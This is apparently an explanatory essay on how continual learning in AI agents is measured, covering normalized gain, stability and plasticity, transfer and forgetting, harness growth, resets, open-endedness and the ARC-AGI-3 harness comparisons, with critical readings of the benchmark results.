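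Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context leads on both measures in the paper, with a reward of 22.3% and a gain of 25.4%, meaning that experience brought it about a quarter of the way from its own starting level to the maximum. The gain varied widely between tasks. Calculations from the paper's raw totals put it at 71% of that distance in furniture sales, between 23% and 25% in the database, radio and bug-fixing tasks, 7% in patient survival and 3% in poker. Furniture sales accounts for nearly half of the average gain but has only 12 problems.

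In the database task, a learner could also reach the maximum score only by luck, because it would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about an unfamiliar database. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the system missed 75% of what it could have learned.

The leaderboard averages differ from those in the paper, most of all for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, whose gain is twice as large on the leaderboard. The radio monitoring results are the same in both, so the difference must come from the other tasks or from how the averages are calculated. This discrepancy is a good reason not to give much weight to gaps of a few points.

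### Whether plain context beats memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Plain context earned the highest normalized reward with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the evidence that it learns more is weaker. With GPT-5.4, the gains in the paper are nearly equal, at 20.2 ± 5.9 for Mem0 and 20.1 ± 9.1 for plain context, and Mem0 is ahead on the leaderboard.

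The raw totals also show that the two have different strengths:

| Task | Normalized gain, plain context (%) | Normalized gain, Mem0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 57 | 42 |
| Radio monitoring | 38 | 20 |
| Database questions | 24 | 36 |
| Bug fixing | 7 | 27 |
| Patient survival | −2 | −3 |
| Poker | −4 | −2 |

The radio result fairly clearly favors plain context. The bug-fixing result is much less certain, because the five runs with plain context varied widely. Mem0 retrieves only ten memories at a time, which may explain the general pattern. Ten memories may be enough for a question about prices but not for a map of 13 channels built up over 90 scans.

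Mem0 has an equal gain but a lower reward because its stateless scores were lower on five of the six tasks. If its harness really makes GPT-5.4 worse at the start, that matters to users, and reward is the better guide. If the low starting scores were due to chance, Mem0's measured gain is an overestimate.

Results with the other memory systems are mixed. ACE gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. A notepad did worse than plain context with Sonnet 4.6 but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the Gemini difference is well within the margin of error. These results suggest that none of these tools clearly improved on plain context and that ACE was probably worse. The sequences are also fairly short, which favours plain context because a complete history is more likely to fit into the model's input.

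Keeping experience can make a system perform worse. Five of the 12 systems won fewer chips at poker with their experience than without it. The largest drop was for Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won about 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands without its experience and 115 with it. Asawa and colleagues report that memory tools often introduced false generalisations and outdated beliefs. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found their agents less reliable in sessions without resets, and that reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks improved reliability.

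### Stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may carry useful knowledge into a changed environment, while another loses much of it but quickly learns again. In continual learning research, stability is the ability to keep and reuse old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge. The two can conflict because a system that revises its beliefs easily may also discard correct ones.

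Asawa and colleagues estimate both by dividing each task into blocks with similar conditions, such as hands against the same type of opponent. On the first problem of a new block, the system has had no feedback on the new conditions and can use only what it learned before. They count the gain on these opening problems as stability and the gain on all the others as plasticity:

stability = share of opening problems × (stateful − stateless average on them) / (maximum − overall stateless average)

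plasticity = share of other problems × (stateful − stateless average on them) / (maximum − overall stateless average)

The two figures add up to the normalized gain.

In a hypothetical task with 40 questions in two blocks of 20, the maximum score on each question is 1 and the stateless system always scores 0.20. The stateful system scores 0.20 on question 1, because it has no experience yet. It scores 0.60 on question 21, the first after the change, and 0.50 on the other 38. The two opening questions average 0.40 and make up 5% of the task, so stability is 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.80, or about 1%. Plasticity is 0.95 × 0.30 / 0.80, or about 36%.

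This system carried its knowledge over very well, yet its stability figure is tiny because few questions come at the start of a block. One of those is the first question of all, when the system has nothing to carry over. The figures are useful for comparing systems on the same tasks, but a system's plasticity will usually exceed its stability however much it remembers.

In such comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, and plain context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability. Most of their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and they lost information when the conditions changed.

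In the paper's example of poor stability, an agent in the furniture task reacted too strongly to its latest score. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast almost flat sales of about 228 a year. After its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 beds to 580 within four years. Its earlier view of long-term demand had little influence on either forecast.

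Another example shows a weakness in the division between plasticity and stability. At the 15th study in the survival task, an agent found that the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, though earlier studies had included such variables. The agent dismissed the groups as belonging to a different study and gave all 28 the same estimates, which earned it almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, but the agent had failed to reuse old evidence, which they elsewhere treat as a failure of stability. Their formula classifies a gain or loss by when it occurs in a block, even though old knowledge can also be useful in the middle of one.

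### Other ways to control for prior ability

Gain measures how much experience helped a particular system, but prior knowledge can still affect the result. A model that saw many messy databases in training may know which oddities to look for, and may therefore learn more from ten questions than a model that didn't, even if both have the same stateless score. Chollet would want to account for that difference in prior knowledge, but someone choosing a system may not care where its learning ability came from.

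FutureSim includes an experiment in which agents begin from an equal start, and EdgeBench compares continued work with independent restarts. Epoch AI plots models' scores on the card game Earthborne Rangers against the scores that their general capability would predict. A model that scores above its prediction may have learned during the game, or it may have known more about such games beforehand. A stateless run of the same model could help separate these explanations.

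Researchers also have to repeat the comparison with a stateless run for each new generation of models. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, built on models released between December 2025 and April 2026, although other leaderboards on the same website already included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may learn more from the six tasks, or they may start with higher scores and have less to gain.

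## Keeping what was learned and using it on the next job

An agent that has learned one job may do the next one better, but it may then do the first one worse. Retention is how much of its earlier performance a system keeps after it moves on to other tasks, and forgetting is the loss of that performance. Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance in another. In forward transfer, earlier learning affects a later task, and in backward transfer, later learning affects an earlier one. According to Asawa and colleagues, researchers traditionally used these measures on sequences of supervised tasks, in which a network learns from labelled examples.

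### A score matrix for three tasks

Suppose an office agent learns to process invoices, then expense claims, then travel bookings. We test it on all three jobs at the start and again after it has learned each one. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| When we test | Invoices | Expense claims | Travel bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After learning invoices | 70 | 45 | 30 |
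| After learning expense claims | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| After learning travel bookings | 55 | 75 | 80 |

The agent's invoice score rises from 30 to 70 while it works on invoices, then falls to 55 as it learns the other two jobs, a 15-point loss from forgetting. It has kept everything it learned about expense claims.

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the agent has learned the first i tasks, with i = 0 at the start. If there are T tasks,

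backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every task except the last

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j) over every task except the first

Here the backward changes are −15 for invoices and 0 for expense claims, so backward transfer is −7.5. The forward changes are 15 for expense claims and 10 for travel bookings, so forward transfer is 12.5. Backward transfer can also be positive, for example if the agent learns a tax rule from expense claims that helps it with invoices.

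The agent could also learn from the tests, which would raise its later scores. To prevent this, we can test a copy of the agent and then delete the copy. If the weights are frozen, we only need to copy its context and memory.

Improvement on one task doesn't show that what the agent learned transfers to others, so we have to give it another job to find out. The score for expense claims rises from 45 to 75 with practice, but it could have done so even if the score for travel bookings had stayed at 30. The agent may have learned to check every total before submitting, which would help with many jobs, or the department's preferred date format for claims, which would help only with those claims.

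*CLIN* (2023) measures the effects of earlier experience and new practice separately. Its agent, from the Allen Institute for AI, worked in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant. In new environments, earlier experience raised the agent's first score by 4 points, and practice there added another 17. On new tasks, earlier experience added 13 points and practice added 7. The total gains of 21 and 20 points were almost equal, but practice contributed most of the gain in new environments, while earlier experience contributed most of it on new tasks.

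The gain described in the previous section is close to forward transfer, because it compares scores on the same problems with and without earlier experience. Calculating the gain doesn't require retesting the system on old problems, so a system can have a large gain and still forget a lot.

### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses assignments that build on one another. It has 120 "ladders" of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. More than 50 professionals wrote the ladders, which cover 89 roles in 12 fields.

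In one ladder, a chip team uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. At level 1, the agent finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. At level 2, it uses what it found to explain why one of the chip's counters is wrong. It then adapts the fixes to the old core, checks the security of the result and writes a notice of known faults for customers.

A separate grading agent checks each submission against a list of criteria, 27 on average, and the submission must meet all of them. The grader agreed with human judges on 96.9% of 732 criteria. They disagreed on about 23 criteria across 60 submissions, and a single disagreement can turn a pass into a fail. Verdicts on whole levels are therefore probably less reliable than verdicts on single criteria.

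Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole exam twice. In the first run, each agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could revise its work once. The table gives six of the 17 results.

| System | Levels passed, one submission (%) | Levels passed, with revision (%) | Ladders finished, one submission (%) | Ladders finished, with revision (%) |
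|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2 | 47.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0 | 40.2 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Hermes-Agent | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Opus 5 did best in both runs, but even with revision it passed fewer than half of the levels and finished only 28 ladders. Across all 17 systems, the median improvement with feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

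### Why completion does not measure learning

All these agents kept their memories from one ladder to the next. Zhao and colleagues note that a matched run with a reset before each ladder would show how much those memories contribute, but they don't report one. The completion scores therefore reflect both what the agents learned during the exam and what they could already do.

A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and has a 76% chance of passing any level it reaches. On average, the share of levels it passes is

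(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.47

and it finishes 0.76⁵, or about 25%, of the ladders. Opus 5 scored 47.7% and 23.3%. It may well have learned a great deal, but an agent with no ability to learn could get almost the same results.

The pass rates at each level don't measure forgetting either. In the run with revision, the median system passed level 1 on 62.5% of the ladders and level 5 on 8.3%. But a failure ends the ladder, and every level the agent didn't reach counts as failed. The later levels also have more criteria, averaging 37 at level 5 and 19 at level 1.

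If we count only the agents that reached a level, the trend reverses, and the median pass rate rises from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. The rates cover only the ladders on which an agent passed every earlier level, which tend to suit it best, and the agent also brings experience from those levels. The figures mix these two effects, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the rise doesn't mean the later assignments are easier.

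Some of the continuity also comes from files rather than the agent's memory. At least 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and the simulated applications keep any records the agent changed. For example, an agent that opens its list of bug fixes from level 1 may not need to remember writing it.

Researchers can separate these effects because the exam lets them start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs. They could give a fresh agent the same files as one that had worked up to level 3, then compare the two on the ladders where the experienced agent got that far. Any advantage for the experienced agent would have to come from something other than the files.

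To show transfer, feedback from level 2 would have to help the agent at level 3 or on a different ladder. Revising a failed level doesn't show this, because the agent is still doing the same assignment with a hint, and a second attempt can also succeed by luck.

Sonnet 5 may have carried some lessons forward, since it improved by 9.2 points at level 1 and by 16.7 points at level 4. But it also reached level 4 more often in the second run and could revise its work at that level too, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from earlier lessons.

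Chance also affects the comparison, since the two runs were separate. With Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed level 1 slightly less often when it could revise its work (55.8%) than when it couldn't (56.7%). An extra attempt can't by itself cause a failure, so either the runs differed by chance or the agent's memories hurt its performance. In the comparison of three Gemini models in Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than the older 3.7 Flash in both runs, but small differences between single runs are weak evidence that the newer model learns less.

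### Research with and without a fresh start

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison the exam lacks. The agents did machine-learning research, such as building models to forecast traffic or electricity use. The tasks came in sequences of three to five, drawn from nine families, and the agent usually had 30 minutes for each task.

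In the stateful runs, an agent kept its conversation, code and results from one task to the next. In the stateless runs, it began each task in a new session with an empty workspace. Both used the same model, tasks and time limit. The agents never saw their scores on the hidden test data while they worked, and the datasets had neutral names so that the agents couldn't recognise well-known ones.

Qin and colleagues measured the quality of the first valid solution, the quality of the final one and how quickly the agent found good solutions. For the last of these, they took the average over time of the best hidden score so far:

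U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time allowed, and best(t) is the highest score among the solutions the agent had submitted by time t, or zero if none was valid. Suppose two agents have 30 minutes and each submits one valid solution, which scores 80. One submits it after 6 minutes and gets U = 80 × 24/30 = 64. The other submits it after 18 minutes and gets 80 × 12/30 = 32. The first agent is 32 points ahead on search, although their final scores are the same.

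The results cover 32 tasks per agent and leave out the first task in each sequence, when the agent has no earlier experience to use. Gains are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Stateless final score | Gain in final score | Gain in first solution | Gain in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
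| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 20.9 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. The stateful agents led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through a task, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

Most of the benefit seems to come from a faster start. With experience, Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and Sonnet 4.6 submitted its first 8.6 minutes sooner. Qin and colleagues also compared the runs from the first valid solution onwards, counting only improvement over that solution's score. On this measure, all five agents did worse with experience than without it. An agent that already has working forecasting code can adjust it and submit early. This transfer is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at improving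 a solution.

The smaller search gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, three times, and its search gains varied by as much as 7.1 points. That variation is larger than the average search gain of Sol or GPT-5.4, although they call it small relative to the overall effects. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are harder to explain by chance.

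The gains from experience also depend on the time limit. In one family of tasks, Qin and colleagues gave Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task. With more time, its final and search gains shrank, probably because the stateless agent could catch up, but the gain in its first solution grew, perhaps because longer tasks gave the stateful agent more to learn from. Short tasks may therefore make experience look more valuable than it would be in a project lasting weeks.

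### How closely the tasks are related

Experience can help only when tasks have something in common, so low transfer could mean that the agent learned badly or that the earlier tasks taught nothing useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling how the tasks are related. Its compositional sequences are designed so that later tasks can reuse parts of solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. It compares these with "naive" sequences, which do not guarantee such reuse.

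For example, the first two tasks in a compositional coding sequence might be to write a function that reads dates and a function that sorts records, and the third might be to write a program that needs both. An agent with a good memory could reuse its earlier work. In a naive sequence, the third program might need neither function, so the same memory would help little.

Shu and colleagues tested memory systems on coding, research and language tasks. The naive sequences did little to distinguish the memory designs, while the compositional ones showed more clearly which designs could take in new knowledge. Memory often brought only limited gains in naive sequences and on held-out tasks, and it sometimes made performance worse.

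Compositional sequences show whether an agent can reuse relevant experience, and naive sequences show whether it can ignore irrelevant experience. In a naive sequence, a gain near zero is reasonable, but a loss may mean that irrelevant experience is hurting the agent's performance. Real work probably falls between the two kinds of sequence, so neither result alone predicts how much an agent will improve in a particular office.

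*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, also uses tasks that are related by design. The agent completes two related basic tasks before each advanced one, and researchers compare the result with a direct attempt at the advanced task. An improvement could still come from general familiarity with the environment. Having the agent practice on two unrelated tasks would help test for this, but none of the benchmark's three settings includes it.

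Qin and colleagues included a control of this kind in a smaller experiment on forecasting for energy systems. Every task started in a fresh session, so code and conversation could not carry over. The experiment instead used cards that summarised earlier experiments, with their evidence, recommendations and conditions of failure. Some agents got cards from the same sequence of tasks, some got cards from an unrelated sequence, and some got none.

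Relevant cards were not reliably better than unrelated ones. They improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but all three searched less efficiently. Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite result, with a first solution 2.9 points worse and a search score 25.6 points better. Relevant cards did little to improve any agent's final solution, and they made Sol's worse.

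Records of the runs suggest that one reason is that some very specific cards led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model. A lesson that was correct for one dataset narrowed the agent's search on the next. An accurate note can still lead an agent to try the wrong thing, so it is hard to judge a memory by the accuracy of its contents.

### Forgetting without any new learning

In the score matrix, the agent forgot how to process invoices while it learned other jobs. An agent can also lose old abilities because someone changes its harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding tools, skills or helper agents in stages. A skill here is a reusable written procedure, and a helper agent is a specialist, such as one that handles email, to which the main agent can delegate work.

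The benchmark has 17 sequences of three to six stages, with 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 helper agents. Each sequence starts with the most widely needed capabilities and adds more specialised ones later. Later stages remove nothing, so an agent that could solve a task at stage 1 still has everything it needs at stage 4, but it also has many more options to choose from.

Ke and colleagues first tested systems that carried no experience between stages. The weights and memory were the same at every stage, so new learning could not have damaged old knowledge. Any loss beyond random variation had to come from the larger harness.

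The tasks come from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of business workflows, and Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks that mostly involve software. The table compares agents' pass rates when they had only the capabilities a task needed with their pass rates when they had the full set available at that stage. The last column gives the largest relative loss on earlier tasks.

| What grows | Pass rate in EnterpriseOps-Gym, needed only → full set (%) | Pass rate in Agents' Last Exam, needed only → full set (%) | Largest loss on earlier tasks (%) |
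|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0 → 30.2 | 11.6 → 12.2 | −5.3 |
| Skills | 18.9 → 18.9 | 7.4 → 8.3 | −4.0 |
| Helper agents | 6.5 → 8.8 | 5.3 → 4.2 | −34.7 |

Extra tools helped overall but increased token use. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the agents used 75.8 million tokens with the full set of tools and 27.2 million with only the tools they needed. Average performance can rise even when performance on some earlier tasks falls, so Ke and colleagues measure the two separately.

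The 34.7% loss occurred when Codex had to choose among a growing number of helper agents in Agents' Last Exam. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, the project's website, also lists it as the largest case. The figure is a relative loss, not a drop of 34.7 percentage points in the pass rate. With the full set of helpers, Codex passed about 4% of the 63 tasks, or two to three of them, and a loss of a third at that level would be only one or two tasks. The result is good evidence that this kind of forgetting can happen, but a poor guide to how large it usually is.

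The paper's opening overview reports larger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents. This difference is another reason not to treat any one percentage as the drop caused by a larger harness.

Ke and colleagues looked for the cause in EnterpriseOps-Gym by comparing tasks that agents could still solve with tasks they no longer could. When agents carried over no experience, their choice of helpers changed by 13% on the first group and 25% on the second. The agents stopped calling a helper that had been part of an earlier success more often than they were distracted by irrelevant new ones.

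Agents sometimes did much better when they could learn between stages. Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites the harness code, raised the pass rate with helper agents in EnterpriseOps-Gym from 8.8% to 18.5%. But on the same kind of test in Agents' Last Exam, most learning methods did no better than an agent without experience.

Better retention could also come with worse performance on new tasks. Meta-Harness and GEPA, a method that revises an agent's instructions, both had positive backward transfer when the number of tools grew in Agents' Last Exam, meaning the agents did better on old tasks. But their forward transfer, which Ke and colleagues measure on the tasks added at each stage, was −11.1% for Meta-Harness and −28.5% for GEPA, so the agents did worse on the tasks they had most recently prepared for.

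Learning in stages may itself lower scores slightly. The best method for writing new skills reached 23.6% when it learned from all the experience together and 22.1% when the same experience arrived in stages. Meta-Harness reached 20.3% when all the helper agents were available from the beginning and 18.5% when they arrived gradually. The second difference is within the gradual condition's margin of error of about 2.5 points.

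These experiments only add capabilities. In real deployments, companies also replace and remove them, so an agent may remember a tool that no longer exists. Ke and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

### When a reset helps

A reset removes mistakes as well as useful knowledge. Voss reported that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents were less reliable in sessions without resets, which suggests that the harm from keeping mistakes can outweigh the benefit of keeping knowledge.

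*LongDS-Bench* (2026) offers a possible explanation from long data-analysis sessions. Agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages of a session than in the early stages. They explored the data and wrote code at the beginning, then relied more and more on that work and checked less. An early error, such as a wrongly filtered table, could then affect many later answers without the agent noticing.

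The benchmark also includes an experiment in which researchers reset the working environment partway through a session and compared the later answers with those from an uninterrupted session. The reset helped on tasks where the uninterrupted session had gone badly and hurt where it had gone well. This fits the idea that a reset is worthwhile when the agent's earlier work is unreliable.

Part of that pattern would probably appear even if resets had no effect. The researchers grouped the tasks by the accuracy of the uninterrupted sessions, and some of those sessions will have gone badly by chance. On a second attempt, those tasks would tend to go better and tasks that had gone unusually well would tend to go worse, with or without a reset. Researchers could help separate chance from the effect of resets by running each uninterrupted session twice, using the first run to group the tasks and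 the second for the comparison with the reset.

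## What makes a task open-ended

Most agents in the previous section had a specific output to produce, such as an electricity forecast or a notice of known faults. An agent with less guidance may have to work out what needs doing. Researchers call such work open-ended, but they use the word in several ways, and a task can be open-ended in one sense but not in another.

### Three uses of the word

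Goel and colleagues call FutureSim open-ended because the agent must decide what to do. In this sense, a task is more open-ended when it leaves more for the agent to decide.

In everyday speech, an open-ended question has no single right answer, such as "How should we redesign the park?"

The third use comes from research on processes that keep producing new things, such as biological evolution. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer tries to predict future products from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are

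novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnable: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition means that there is always a later product that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more products makes later ones easier to predict.

Suppose a system designs aircraft and an engineering student studies the designs in order. After ten designs, she can predict the 11th fairly well but not the 20th. After 19 designs, she can predict the 20th but not the 40th. The system is open-ended for her as long as this continues. Hughes and colleagues add that a mouse might find every design new but learn nothing, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might understand them all and find nothing new.

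Random static on a television fails the test of novelty. Once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of noise, the pictures may stay novel, but they are no longer learnable, because the observer can't use earlier kinds of noise to predict the next one.

A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time, even if it has a very large number of tasks. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

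Their definition describes a system that produces things, while Goel and colleagues describe the situation an agent is in. We can connect the two by treating the environment as the system and the agent as its observer. An environment that stays novel and learnable gives the agent a reason to keep adapting, but whether the agent can keep learning also depends on its memory. In another of the 2024 paper's examples, someone reads increasingly hard Wikipedia articles and eventually forgets what a derivative is, which makes the article on the chain rule harder to follow. An agent that loses its early notes could likewise stop learning while there is still plenty to learn from its environment.

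### Chess, an unexplained game, a shop and research

The three senses give different answers for four familiar activities:

| Activity | The agent must decide what to do | The results stay novel and learnable | There is no single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Only which legal move to make | For a time, if the player is a program that keeps improving | No, the rules determine who won |
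| Unexplained video game | Yes, including what to aim for | Only until the player knows the whole game | No, the designer has fixed how to win |
| Running a shop | Yes | Depends on the shop | Yes |
| Scientific research | Yes | Yes | Yes for choosing a question, often no for answering it |

Hughes and colleagues count programs that learn by playing against themselves as open-ended, even though a game such as chess has a stated goal and a list of legal moves. They do so because they treat each successive version of the program as a product. Their main example is the Go program AlphaGo. People could improve against it by studying its play, but it kept finding strategies that beat them.

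A player in an unexplained video game has a lot to decide because they don't know the goal. But the game is short and its rules are fixed, so the player soon stops encountering anything unexpected.

A shopkeeper decides what to stock, what to charge and whether to open on Sundays, and several combinations of choices may work equally well. The shop might meet the formal definition of open-endedness if it keeps inventing products, but it produces little that is new if it reorders the same goods every week.

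Research comes closest to being open-ended in all three senses. Scientists choose their questions, and each discovery can make the next one easier to understand. A particular question may still have only one answer, as with the mass of the electron.

### Why open tasks are hard to score

Scoring a task requires a rule for deciding which of two results is better. The rules of chess provide one, but shopkeeping has no such rule, since one shopkeeper may want a high profit and another a loyal group of regular customers. A tester could rank them by profit. Telling both shopkeepers to pursue profit would make the task less open, but without that instruction, the score would be less fair to the one who had a different goal.

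Research tasks are also hard to score because a tester cannot list discoveries that nobody has foreseen. Experts can judge a result afterwards, but they may disagree or need years to see its value. Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective and are increasingly unpredictable by design. In a domain as broad as mathematics, such a system might endlessly produce obscure theorems that are correct and new. If its results become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer judge them well.

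Test designers often make open-ended tasks scorable by setting a fixed goal that the scorer knows and the agent has to discover. FutureSim takes a slightly different approach, letting agents propose any answer to questions that later events settle. Neither approach tests whether an agent can choose a worthwhile goal of its own, which is a large part of what people mean by open-ended work.

### ARC-AGI-3, a small world without instructions

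ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a list of legal actions and a 64 × 64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It might press a button, see a shape rotate and guess that the shape has to fit into a gap. If it then completes the level, the guess was probably right.

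It is hard to say whether ARC-AGI-3 is open-ended. Goel and colleagues classify it as open-ended and give its longest run as 7,800 actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test's mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended, and its scope as tightly bounded. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agent has to find the goal, but the designers already know it and can therefore score every level automatically.

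The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If the person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. With 20 actions the agent scores 25%, and with 10 or fewer it scores 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight because they require a deeper understanding of the game. Only actions that change the game count, so an agent doesn't lose points for thinking longer between moves.

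An agent's score also depends on the choice of human baseline. At launch, according to The Decoder, the baseline was the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. In September, ARC Prize defined it as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person 15, an agent that took 15 would score 44% against the first baseline and 100% against the second. A change like this could roughly double a low score, but it couldn't account for the rise that followed.

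At the March 2026 release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder, though Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score at launch at 0.51%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% at the one effort setting tested, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness that used features designed by OpenAI.

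By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, close to Astra's result in the second harness, so the November scores aren't evidence of a rise from 62.7%.

On the same list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where a model infers a pattern from a few fixed examples. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet scored 83.9% and Inkling 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses may explain part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but it suggests that skill at fixed puzzles is a poor predictor of how well a model can explore.

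### Testing a model with or without its own harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but the rest of its reasoning is gone at the next request. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

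| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses scores from different effort levels, maximum for the first and high for the second. When the effort level is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Astra scored higher with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

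The weights were the same, so the gap must come from what the two harnesses carried from one request to the next. Astra could work out the games, but in the standard harness it probably lost part of its understanding and had to rebuild it from its notes. The 62.7% therefore reflects both how well Astra solves unfamiliar games and how well it decides what to write down.

OpenAI had made a similar case for the older GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's overall score with these settings at 38.3% and its official score at 7.8%. That would be almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI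 claims only a threefold one. The 38.3% probably refers to the public games, on which Sol had officially scored 13.33%, and the 7.8% to games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. If so, the 38.3% can't be compared with either the 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.16%.

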